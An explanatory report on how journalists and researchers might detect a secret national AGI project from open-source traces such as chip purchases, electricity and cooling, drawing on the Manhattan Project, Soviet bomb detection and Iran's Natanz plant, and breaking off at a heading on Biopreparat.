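# Open-Source Signs of a Secret National AGI Project

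## What a secret AGI project would need, and what outsiders could see

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though definitions vary. A secret national AGI project would be an effort to build such AI that a state runs or directs, and whose existence, purpose or progress it withholds from the public. Journalists and independent researchers cannot read the files of such a project. They can look for open-source indicators: signs that people without secret sources can observe, such as a building permit, a public tender, a satellite image or a gap in a scientist's publications. ("Open-source" has its intelligence-trade sense here, and nothing to do with free software.)

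In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged lawmakers in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to AGI. It defined AGI as systems that match or beat people in all cognitive domains and outdo the sharpest minds at every task. The commission wanted multiyear contracting authority and money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI goods a "DX" rating, the top priority in US defense procurement, which moves an order ahead of a supplier's other work. The recommendation doesn't mention secrecy, and its tools would make secrecy harder, since every firm that received a DX-rated order for AI servers would learn how urgently the government wanted them.

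*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a three-hour workshop in which six professional forecasters and five specialists in US AI policy estimated how likely such a project is. They assumed that an AI that speeds up research on AI algorithms tenfold will first appear in the United States by 2035. On average, their median probability that a US government-led project would build and acquire the first such system was 34%, with a 90% interval of 11 to 61%. "Government-led" meant that the government decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished model, so regulation alone would not count. The policy specialists gave a higher probability (40%) than the forecasters (28%), and discussion barely changed anyone's estimate. The forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was 13% on a similar question about "transformative AI".

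The figure is therefore uncertain, and it doesn't forecast secrecy. Its breakdown is more useful to outside observers. Participants gave 14 of the 34 percentage points to a government-led consortium of laboratories, 9 to a single private contractor, 4 to a company that the government nationalizes midway, 3 to legal compulsion of a company, and only 4 to a government laboratory that builds the system itself. In most of these cases, the state could work inside publicly known data centers. Participants also put a 46% probability on military or intelligence control if a government-led project reaches AGI first. Multiplying 34% by 46% gives a probability of about 16% for the kind of project most likely to be secret.

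The AI programs that governments openly run as of late 2026 are more modest. The White House site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* lists an AI-for-science program called the Genesis Mission alongside data center permits, technology exports and school programs. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 first-year Genesis projects, on subjects such as fusion and enzyme design. The European Commission, in *Turning strategy into action* (2026), opened a public competition to train one open model of at least 400 billion parameters on EU supercomputers. China's planners have committed only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated in Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*.

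Official vocabulary is a poor guide to whether a secret AGI project exists. On October 4, 2026, President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", as Fortune reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force coordinates AI strategy and has 120 days to recommend ways of overseeing the technology, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Its name is weak evidence of a project to build superintelligence, because the administration had told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in official documents. The Chinese term in the Five-Year Plan is also ambiguous. It can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general artificial intelligence", and on the reading in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* it need not carry the connotations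 of the English "AGI".

Two ideas from statistics help in weighing such clues. A likelihood ratio is how many times likelier a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For the words "super intelligence" in the name of a US agency, the ratio is about 1, because ordinary AI offices now use them too. A base rate is how common something is before considering the particular evidence. Suppose that one large data center in a thousand belonged to a secret project. Finding a clue ten times likelier at such a site than elsewhere would raise the chance that a given data center was part of the project to only about one in a hundred. False alarms can also do harm. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* warns that overconfident claims of an imminent US project could lead other nations to launch their own.

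### The inputs and their traces

A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. It uses computing power, or compute, which comes from hardware that somebody has to buy, house, power and cool.

| Input | Trace it leaves | Who could notice | Secret most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Orders, tenders, customs and resale records | Suppliers, trade reporters, researchers who read procurement notices | Purpose, if the buyer is a military or intelligence body |
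| A building | Land sales, permits, construction crews, large roofs | Neighbors, local reporters, satellite analysts | Existence |
| Electricity | Grid applications, substations, on-site turbines | Utilities, regulators, residents | Existence, and a rough idea of scale |
| Cooling | Chillers, cooling towers, water permits | Satellite analysts, water utilities | Purpose, since dense AI chips need more cooling than most computers |
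| Money | Budget lines, contracts, large sums without explanation | Legislators, auditors, budget reporters | Existence |
| A few hundred to a few thousand specialists | Job advertisements, sudden moves, missing papers | Colleagues, students, recruiters | Purpose and progress |

Electricity is the easiest of these to quantify. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, draws up to 700 watts, or roughly 1 kilowatt including its share of the server and network around it. A cluster of 100,000 H100s therefore needs about 100 megawatts (MW) for its computers. Facility power, the total electricity a data center can draw, including cooling, is typically about 1.3 times as much, so the site needs about 130 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a study of how states could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty, gives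 a similar estimate. It puts 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, similar to 5,500 US homes, which scales to 120 MW for 100,000 chips, or about 110,000 homes.

Chips differ in computing power, so analysts often count in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e equals the peak performance of one H100. For example, Lux in Tennessee, the first Genesis Mission supercomputer, has just over 4,000 AMD chips and a rated peak of 20 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. An H100 peaks at about 2 petaflops in the same arithmetic, so Lux comes to roughly 10,000 H100e. That is a tenth of the compute of the cluster in the power calculation, with only a twenty-fifth as many chips.

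The 130 MW figure assumes H100s, and newer hardware would need less power. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, 100,000 H100e would need about 32 MW after three years. Training methods improve faster, by a factor of about three each year on the estimate they use, so a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. A state could therefore repeat what others did two years earlier in a much smaller building, but these gains would help it less if it wanted to lead, because its rivals would use them to train more capable models.

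A project could also split its computing across many sites. Scher and Thiergart consider 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each, training one model together over long-distance links, and think a state could probably hide each one. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers above 10 MW at around 500 worldwide, and most data center electricity went to work other than AI, so a 6 MW site would not stand out. Cooling would not necessarily reveal a site either, since some H100s are air-cooled. Naval reactors could supply the power. The US has at least 100, each delivering tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. The loss of efficiency from splitting up is less certain. Scher and Thiergart's 30% penalty is an illustration, and they say nobody knows how far long-distance training will get.

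Splitting the cluster does not reduce the number of chips, however. All 100,000 must still come from a supply chain with a few manufacturers and fewer than 20 relevant fabrication plants, which is why Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than buildings. Their advice suits treaty inspectors with a right to see records, but a reporter has no such right. They expect developers to split clusters to evade detection mainly under a treaty that forbids large runs. Without such a ban, they expect large runs to stay in a few big data centers, and a government in a hurry would have to value secrecy a good deal to accept the delay and expense of 20 small ones.

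The cost of a secret AGI project would be hard to hide in an open budget. At an assumed $30,000 each, 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion before construction. The agencies in the Genesis Mission have together committed more than $5 billion, and both chambers of Congress turned down a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Sums of this size attract hearings and press coverage. They could be much less noticeable in a classified budget or in a large technology company's capital spending.

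People are a secret project's least predictable input. An engineer who changes jobs, or resigns over what the job turned out to be, can quickly reveal things that photographs would not show. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblowers and interviews among the more promising ways to check what a state is doing with AI.

### Existence, purpose and progress

States have kept the existence, purpose or progress of their large projects secret. The United States ran a spy-satellite agency, the National Reconnaissance Office, from 1961 but did not admit its existence until 1992. In 1974 the CIA concealed the purpose of a project that was in plain view. It sent a huge ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, into the Pacific, supposedly to mine the seabed, and used it to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. Mining was the project's cover, an innocent activity that explains what outsiders can see of a secret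 one. In the late 1940s the Soviet Union kept its progress toward an atomic bomb secret. American officials knew it was working on one, but the CIA thought mid-1953 the most probable date for the first bomb, and the Soviets tested theirs in August 1949.

A project can lose one of these secrets and keep the others, and each input puts some of them at more risk than others. A 130 MW building is almost impossible to hide, so its owner will lose secrecy of existence, in the sense that people will know a large facility is there. Observers can't tell from its power lines whether it trains a state's AGI model or serves a company's chatbot. To learn its purpose, they need to find out who bought the chips, who works there, and who has the authority to start and stop the training. Commercial AI makes a cover story easy to find. The Department of Energy's page *The Genesis Mission* (2025) lists national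 security among the mission's aims, alongside energy and basic science, and nothing visible in a machine hall distinguishes one kind of model from another.

Algorithmic progress is even harder to see from outside, because a better algorithm needs no permit or substation. A chip count gives observers a rough idea of how large a training run a project could attempt, but if training methods really improve threefold in a year, that estimate quickly becomes outdated.

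### Watching from inside and from abroad

The value of any trace depends on where the observer is. In an open society, the paperwork can be remarkably complete. When the EU ordered a new AI supercomputer in August 2026, The Standard's *EU orders AI supercomputer from Bull as demand exceeds capacity* reported the builder, the price (€387.8 million), the chipmaker (AMD), the site in Finland and the expected start in the second half of 2027. For the far larger "AI gigafactories" that the EU plans next, the supercomputing body EuroHPC JU published even a deadline extension in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Local newspapers, utility regulators, courts and legislators add more records, and employees can talk to reporters, at some risk.

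That density makes missing records informative. If a town in Ohio had no permit, no utility filing and no complaint from a neighbor, an observer could be fairly confident that nobody was building a 130 MW data center there. Missing records are much less informative about what a data center is for, because the United States already runs classified computers and has so many commercial AI sites that a state project could sit inside one of them and add hardly anything to the public record.

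Someone studying a closed state from abroad can learn little from a lack of news. Permits may go unpublished, local reporters cannot ask questions, and an engineer who talks may go to prison. Silence about a secret site is therefore about as likely if the site exists as if it does not, so its likelihood ratio is near 1. Satellites can still photograph closed countries as easily as open ones, and the research group Epoch AI estimates computing power from such images. Chip purchases can also leave records in the seller's country. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission judged in 2024 that the United States and like-minded countries held the advantage in advanced semiconductors, so a Chinese project at that time had good reason to buy abroad. US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries, and buyers who want to evade them need middlemen,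 who keep invoices, get into payment disputes and sometimes end up in US courts.

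## The Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1945: what outsiders noticed

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs with British and Canadian partners, is the usual example of a huge undertaking that a government kept secret. The director of the Office of Censorship, the wartime agency that told American editors what they should not print, called it the "best-kept single secret of the war", according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*. But the project's files record more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, which cites a declassified volume of the official history.

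Late in 1942 the bomb was still mostly theory. By June 1944 the project employed 125,310 people, according to a personnel report used in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Many more people had something to tell, because turnover was high. Construction workers at Hanford, in Washington State, left or lost their jobs at an average rate of 20% a month. The historian Alex Wellerstein estimates that around half a million people, or one American in 250, had worked on the bomb by August 1945.

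The project cost $1.89 billion through the end of 1945, or about $30 billion in 2012 dollars, which is ten times the assumed price of the 100,000 AI chips discussed earlier. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) attributes 63% of that sum to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, 21% to Hanford, which made plutonium, and 4% to Los Alamos in New Mexico, where the scientists designed the bombs. An outsider was therefore far more likely to come across a factory or a building site than a bomb designer. At Oak Ridge, the army acquired 59,000 acres in the last months of 1942 and removed the families who lived there, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

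### Oak Ridge's electricity

Published figures for Oak Ridge's share of American electricity differ by a factor of about 16. A sign at the site, whose text appears in the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside*, gives the share as one-seventh of all the electricity produced in the United States from 1943 to 1945. The figure goes back to the 1987 memoir of Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan District, and the Department of Energy repeated it in several editions of a booklet on the project.

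The physicist Cameron Reed doubted that one site could have used 14% of the country's power while every other war industry was running at full capacity, so he checked the records for *Kilowatts to Kilotons*. Oak Ridge's electricity use peaked in August 1945 at about 200 million kilowatt-hours, an average of 269 MW. The whole country generated about 22,700 million kilowatt-hours in a typical month, so Oak Ridge's peak share was about 0.9%. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the regional utility that supplied the site. Oak Ridge's lines could carry 310 MW, which was 12% of the TVA's capacity. That is closer to one-eighth than one-seventh, so this explanation is only a guess. The 0.9% figure is calculated from public statistics, and Wellerstein accepts it.

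Oak Ridge drew 269 MW, about twice the 130 MW that a site with 100,000 H100s would need. Nobody could have found this load in the national electricity totals, which barely changed from 1943 to 1945. The TVA's engineers could see that Oak Ridge was an enormous customer, but they had good reason to keep quiet and could not tell from the load what the plant made.

### The missing physics papers

Scientists began to keep fission secret before the government did. Fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus, became public knowledge early in 1939. That spring a small group of mostly foreign-born physicists around Leo Szilard tried to stop further publication by voluntary agreement. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official 1945 account, reports that leading American and British physicists accepted but Frédéric Joliot in France refused. The attempt collapsed, but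 in 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit organized a more durable arrangement, in which journal editors sent papers on fission to a committee and authors agreed to hold back the sensitive ones.

The agreement kept the results out of print, but a specialist could notice that they were missing. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had discovered with Konstantin Petrzhak in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without an outside trigger. He looked through American journals, found no new papers on nuclear physics, and concluded that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to restart its own research, according to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. Flerov had published his own discovery in an American journal, and the Americans' failure to respond to it also helped persuade the Soviets,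 according to a later book on the hydrogen bomb cited by a bookseller's blog, JF Ptak Science Books.

Flerov was right, but the gap in the journals was weaker evidence than the story suggests. The Soviet Union had itself suspended nuclear research in 1941 because most of its physicists had moved to other war work, so an American who inferred a Soviet bomb project from a shortage of Soviet fission papers in early 1942 would have been wrong. Flerov's inference was reasonable because he knew that fission had been one of the most active subjects in physics and that a bomb might be possible, so he had less reason to put the silence down to chance. The gap revealed the project's existence and, to someone with his training, its purpose, but not its location or progress. Analysts still look for such gaps in publication, for example among the scientists behind China's secret chip-machine project.

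### A magazine story and a newspaper column

American press censorship was voluntary in the Second World War. The Office of Censorship issued long lists of topics to avoid and tried to stop offending stories before other papers picked them up, but it could not fine anyone. To protect the bomb project, officials asked editors to avoid terms such as "atomic energy", and they added decoys such as "yttrium" to disguise the list's purpose. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was reluctant because any such list showed editors what the government cared about, but he agreed. He later judged the step wise and essential, in a memoir passage quoted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source*.

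In March 1944 the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* ran "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill about a war between the "Sixa" and the "Seilla", which are "Axis" and "Allies" spelled backwards. Its characters have separated pounds of U-235, a rare form of uranium, but have not yet worked out how to control the explosion. This was close to the real situation. Agents from the Manhattan Project's security division questioned Cartmill and his editor, John W. Campbell, according to Berger (1984). Campbell told them that Cartmill had used only material from public libraries, which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Cartmill, Cleve* confirms. The authorities accepted the explanation but asked Campbell to publish no more stories on the subject during the war.

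A German spy would have learned very little from reading "Deadline". Atomic weapons had been a staple of popular fiction and journalism for decades, and Flying Cars and Food Pills, a site on the history of imagined futures, counts hundreds and possibly thousands of earlier examples in print, film and radio. In 1940, for example, *Liberty* magazine ran a serial about a Nazi takeover of America with atomic power. Such stories were about as likely to appear whether or not a bomb project existed, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. The visit from security agents would have been much better evidence, if a spy had heard of it. WordDisk's *Deadline (science fiction story)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, adds that Campbell had already guessed at a project near Los Alamos because so many of his subscribers had moved there. That would be a strong open-source indicator, but the claim has no citation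 and may be a legend.

The worst leak in print appeared the same month. On March 13, 1944, the *Cleveland Press* published an account of a "Forbidden City" by its columnist John Raper, who had vacationed in New Mexico. He named Los Alamos and its scientific director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, estimated the population at 5,000 to 6,000, and described armed guards and mechanics who each made only part of a device. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints the column and explains that it was dangerous because an informed reader who learned that a theoretical physicist was in charge could narrow down the site's purpose.

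Raper's guesses about the purpose of Los Alamos were poor. He reported rumors of poison gas, of new explosives (locals had heard blasts), and of a beam that would stop the engines of German planes. The beam interested him most, but whenever he asked people whether they had heard the story from a driver whose car had stalled, they said they had heard it from a friend. Major Peer de Silva, the head of security at Los Alamos, thought Raper had combined town gossip with an entry in *Who's Who*. Thousands of local construction workers had been on the site, and staff shopped in Santa Fe. The former director of the school that had occupied the land told the site's military commander, Colonel Whitney Ashbridge, that everyone in Santa Fe knew there was some scientific project but had lost interest after a few months without news.

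Groves stopped the column from spreading, and the Office of Censorship blocked a follow-up in *Time* about atom-smashing research on the West Coast. Groves also considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned Raper was in his sixties.

### Compartments and cover stories

Officials divided the work so that few people could reveal its purpose, even if they talked. Most of the workforce did not know what the project was for, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Media censorship*. In the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*, Bill Wilcox, a chemist at Oak Ridge, recalls asking at his job interview what he would be working on and being told only that it was secret. The rules applied to senior staff too, and the physicist Henry Smyth, who ran two divisions, joked that they forbade him to talk to himself.

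The project's cover was often just a dull name. Army engineer districts are named after places, and this one had its first headquarters in Manhattan, so "Manhattan Engineer District" suggested nothing in particular, even after the work moved to Tennessee. For the bomb test in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, the army had a cover story ready. The flash was visible across much of the state, and the nearby air base announced that an ammunition store had blown up. The story lasted the three weeks until the bombing of Hiroshima, after which the army no longer needed it.

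### Who knew what

People near the sites knew that something large and secret was there, while people elsewhere mostly didn't think about it. According to Wellerstein, as relayed by History News Network, the army's work on an atomic "super-weapon" was something of an "open secret" in Washington before Hiroshima. By that account, journalists and officials knew much more about the project than the public did.

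Most members of Congress funded the bomb without knowing it. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman's committee, which looked for waste in war contracts, began asking about the plant at Hanford, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to drop the matter. In 1944 Stimson and his colleagues briefed a handful of congressional leaders so that the money would keep coming. Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. The spending was easy to hide in a war that cost the United States about $300 billion.

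Germany seems to have done little with the clues. Wellerstein finds no sign that the Axis powers used Raper's column. In August 1945 the British were holding ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a bugged country house, and Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news from Hiroshima. German physicists could have noticed the gap in American journals that Flerov noticed. But the German program never moved from the laboratory to the industrial stage, and scientists who thought Germany could not build a bomb during the war had little reason to suspect an American one, even if they saw that papers were missing.

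The Soviet Union knew far more than Germany, mostly through spies. In September 1941, seven months before Flerov's letter, a Soviet agent in London reported that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), which summarizes Holloway's research. Soviet intelligence then obtained the Maud Report, the British study that found a bomb feasible, almost certainly from the civil servant John Cairncross. Stalin authorized new research in September 1942. According to the New York Review of Books, it is unclear whether Flerov's letter alone would have made a difference. Some Russian accounts treat another letter he wrote in 1942, to the State Defense Committee, as decisive. The effects of the letters and the spying are hard to separate, because the officials who read Flerov's letters could compare them with secret reports he had never seen.

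After 1942, open sources could add little to what Soviet spies supplied. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team who worked at Los Alamos from 1944, told the Soviets about the implosion method, in which explosives squeeze the bomb's plutonium core until it detonates. By the beginning of 1945, Soviet intelligence had "a clear general picture of the Manhattan ...", as Holloway writes in *Stalin and the Bomb*. In June, Fuchs gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

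The Soviets still did not hurry. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the reports from England might be planted. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, could read them but not share them with his colleagues. Stalin made the work a high-priority industrial effort only after Hiroshima, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet atomic industry*. Even then, Soviet designers rechecked what Fuchs had sent. A government may therefore respond slowly to news of a rival's secret project because it doubts the report or the importance of the weapon.

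### The same defenses today

If the project happened today, its existence would be the first secret to come out. Companies now photograph most of the world's land every day, so people would soon notice large numbers of construction cranes on 59,000 acres of Tennessee. The displaced families would post about it, and so would some of the thousands of workers who quit each month. Workers can also reveal a site without saying anything. In November 2017 the fitness app Strava published a map of its users' exercise routes, and by January 2018 people had spotted the outlines of remote military bases on it.

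1944-style press censorship would also fail. Groves needed to stop a few wire services and magazines, all American and most sympathetic. Britain still uses voluntary notices asking editors to leave out sensitive military information, but they have no influence over foreign websites or anonymous accounts, and somebody would probably publish the notice itself. During the war, officials could also make a moral claim on editors and workers that a government would struggle to make in peacetime.

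The Manhattan Project absorbed many of the people who could have recognized it. There were few nuclear physicists, and those who moved to Los Alamos or Chicago could no longer study the journals as outsiders. AI has many more specialists, in many countries, and plenty of them enjoy working out what a competitor is doing. But several AI companies already withhold their training methods for commercial reasons, and a researcher who stops publishing may have taken a job at one of them. A drop in publications like the one that alerted Flerov is therefore much weaker evidence of a secret project now.

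Of the Manhattan Project's secrecy measures, compartmentalization would work best for an AGI project today. An electrician who wires a data center does not need to know what its owner will train there, just as Oak Ridge workers did not need to know about the bomb. An AI project would also have commercial cover, which Groves lacked. No company was enriching uranium by the ton in 1943, so anyone who understood the Oak Ridge plants would have understood their purpose.

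### Fallout and the missing AI counterpart

Anyone with the right equipment can detect a nuclear test. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on August 29, 1949, in what is now Kazakhstan, and did not announce it. In the following days and weeks, American and British weather aircraft with special paper filters picked up radioactive particles. Fission leaves many radioactive products that decay at different, known rates, so chemists can calculate when the products formed by measuring their proportions. They can also tell an explosion from an accident at a plant, because the products form all at once in a bomb but build up over months in a reactor.

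President Truman announced the Soviet test three weeks after it took place. One set of filters had revealed it despite the secrecy that misled the CIA about Soviet progress. The filters were part of a detection system that Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission had pressed for, and it was only just ready. Holloway writes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that the test might have stayed secret without it. Even with radioactive samples, some senior American officials did not believe that the Soviets had the bomb until they saw more intelligence.

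An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that nothing like those paper filters will reveal the first superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people in every field of thought. Neither side is likely to know when the other has crossed the threshold, and even the people who built the system may recognize it only gradually. The argument applies to AGI too. A training run ends when a computer writes a file. If a model has a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and each takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a playing card. The machines can start their next job within minutes, so their electricity use need not reveal that the run has ended.

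Fallout can reveal a nuclear test, but a state content with a simple bomb can avoid testing. The uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had never undergone a full test, because its designers trusted the simple mechanism. South Africa later built six uranium bombs without a confirmed test and revealed them only in 1993, after it had dismantled them. Developers of an advanced AI model have to test it heavily, but they can do so on their own computers without releasing anything that an aircraft could collect. Outsiders would have to wait until somebody talked or used the model for something they could see.

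## Iran's Natanz plant and the Soviet Biopreparat program: one found early, one missed for years

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group told reporters about Natanz, a secret uranium enrichment plant, roughly two years after construction began. Biopreparat, a Soviet agency that developed biological weapons behind a front of drug and vaccine work, operated for some 15 years before Western governments heard from a senior insider. Both programs had a civilian explanation that was partly true, and so would a secret government AI project in an ordinary data center.

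### Natanz: first the place, then the purpose

Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to about 4 or 5% for power reactors and about 90% for bombs. Iran enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges, and the same machines can produce either grade.

The Carnegie Endowment (2003) gives 2000 as the likely year construction began at Natanz, while Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programs, gives 2001. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, a coalition of exiles, named Natanz at a press conference in Washington on August 14, 2002. It also named a plant near Arak for making heavy water, which is needed in some reactors suited to producing plutonium. The council's main member, the People's Mojahedin, wanted to overthrow the Iranian government and was then on the US list of terrorist organizations,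 so reporters had good reason to seek confirmation. A State Department spokesman said he could not comment because the matter involved intelligence, according to the Arms Control Association.

In December, the National Council of Resistance of Iran's *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002) gave more details. It describes two halls about 8 meters underground, under 2.5 meters of concrete, and money that bypassed Iran's budget office. The work was disguised as a project to stop the spread of deserts, and a Tehran front company called Kala-Electric bought the equipment. Iran later admitted that a firm with nearly the same name, the Kalaye Electric Company, had made centrifuge parts. But the group said the plant was for producing nuclear fuel, which experts took to mean fuel fabrication, the step that turns uranium into finished reactor fuel. A fabrication plant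 cannot make bomb material, so the group identified the right site but left out the most alarming fact about it, that it was built to enrich uranium.

David Albright and Corey Hinderstein of the Institute for Science and International Security, a small research group in Washington, corrected the description of Natanz. By Albright's account in FDD's *Assessing the U.S. Strikes on Iranian Nuclear Facilities* (2025), a podcast interview, the institute had been looking for an Iranian centrifuge plant for a couple of years. Using the opposition group's directions, it found Arak quickly and Natanz after some work in DigitalGlobe's commercial satellite images. In *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* (December 12, 2002), which CNN covered the same day, Albright and Hinderstein judged that Natanz was most likely a gas centrifuge plant and unlikely to be a fabrication plant.

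The images alone did not settle this. For Arak the institute relied on the photographs, since a heavy water plant has tall towers that an analyst can recognize from above. A centrifuge hall is a large, plain box, and for Natanz the institute also used "other sources", which it did not name. The Natanz images were still suggestive. They showed a security fence around the site and builders putting huge, thick-walled halls underground, which would be unnecessary for an ordinary fuel factory.

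Three months later, Albright and Hinderstein (2003), in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, estimated the plant's capacity from its floor area. The two main halls each measured about 190 by 170 meters, for a total of more than 60,000 square meters. At roughly one square meter per machine, with some floor left over, they could hold about 50,000 centrifuges. At up to 5 separative work units (SWU, the standard measure of enrichment) per machine a year, the plant could reach 250,000 SWU a year. The estimate was close to Iran's plan for more than 50,000 centrifuges, but Iran had told inspectors about that plan in February, before the paper came out, so the estimate may have drawn on it.

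Even a good estimate of the plant's capacity did not reveal its purpose. The plant's size made it easy to see from space, but Albright and Hinderstein accepted that it also supported Iran's claim to be making reactor fuel, since 250,000 SWU is far more than a weapons program needs. They also calculated that 10,000 SWU, or 4% of the capacity, would yield enough highly enriched uranium for three bombs a year.

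### What the inspectors added

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, had asked Iran about the reports in September 2002. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, planned to visit in October, but Iran kept postponing. Albright says the institute published its images because the delays had become ridiculous, and that ElBaradei's office, nervous at first, later called to thank him. ElBaradei visited on February 21 and 22, 2003. Iran then declared two enrichment plants for the first time, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). The smaller pilot plant already had more than 100 of its roughly 1,000 planned centrifuge casings, and the main plant was due to receive its first machines in 2005.

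Building Natanz secretly was not clearly a violation. The version of Iran's IAEA agreement then in force required it to hand over a new plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The breaches that the IAEA listed in June 2003 concerned uranium that Iran had imported in 1991 and not reported. An outside observer who had found the construction site in 2001 could have proved the secrecy but would have had trouble proving a violation.

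Iran kept its progress secret for longer. Officials first said that the centrifuge program had begun in 1997 and that nobody had tested the machines with uranium. In March 2003 they refused inspectors access to one of the Kalaye buildings, saying it was a storeroom and no keys were available. Iran had substantially altered the premises by the time inspectors took swabs there in August, but laboratories still found particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran blamed imported parts. In August it conceded that the program dated from 1985. In October, according to the IAEA's report of November 2003, it admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas between 1999 and 2002. The photographs had led inspectors to the program, but they needed physical samples to find out how far the work had got.

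### Who really found Natanz

The opposition group credits the discovery to its own research and the People's Mojahedin's network inside Iran. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, disagrees in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), relying on a December 2002 article by Mark Hibbs in the trade newsletter *Nuclear Fuel*. Hibbs reported that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year, based on reconnaissance images and purchase records, and that the IAEA had received the site's exact coordinates around the middle of 2002. Lewis thinks somebody leaked the finding to the group, which then got the details wrong. George Tenet, the former CIA director, said in 2004 that it was "flat wrong" to say his agencies were surprised.

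Israel has also claimed the discovery. A 2025 ProPublica article, based on interviews with current and former Israeli intelligence officials, reports that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, found the plant in 2000 and tipped off an Iranian dissident group, which went public two years later. John Negroponte, a former US director of national intelligence, credited opponents of the regime inside Iran, but *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* (Lewis, 2007) points out that he did not yet hold that post in 2002.

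The accounts don't fully agree. ElBaradei told his board in March 2003 that the information had come to the agency's attention in September 2002 (IAEA, 2003), which would be after the press conference and some months after the briefing that Hibbs described. Diplomats might leave a confidential briefing out of a formal statement, and Lewis reports that ElBaradei himself confirmed the briefing's timing to a journalist. Nearly everyone who has spoken about the discovery had a reason to claim credit for it. The claim that the Americans knew before August 2002 still looks fairly solid, because Hibbs published it within months, before the agencies were publicly defending their record. The Israeli claim rests on officials who spoke long after the event, most of them anonymously.

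If Lewis is right, independent researchers confirmed Natanz but did not discover it. Albright's institute had searched for a couple of years without success, although commercial satellites could photograph the whole country. Iran covers about 1.6 million square kilometers, and two large holes in the ground are hard to find or interpret without a tip about where to look. The researchers did tell the public what the plant was for, which the intelligence agencies had not done, and their images put pressure on Iran to let inspectors in.

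Iran responded by declaring Natanz and defending it. After 2003 its leaders divided their nuclear work into an open part with a plausible civilian rationale, which included Natanz, and a smaller covert part, according to Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program*. Iran built another enrichment plant, Fordow, nearly 90 meters inside a mountain near Qom, with room for up to 3,000 centrifuges. Western and Israeli intelligence agencies tracked movements in and out of the mountain, and President Obama revealed the plant in 2009. Albright admits that his institute had not known about it. He and Hinderstein had warned in March 2003 that a small centrifuge plant would be extremely hard to detect. By their figures, 10,000 SWU a year takes at least 2,000 centrifuges, which would fit on about a sixteenth of the floor of one Natanz hall.

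### Biopreparat's civilian cover

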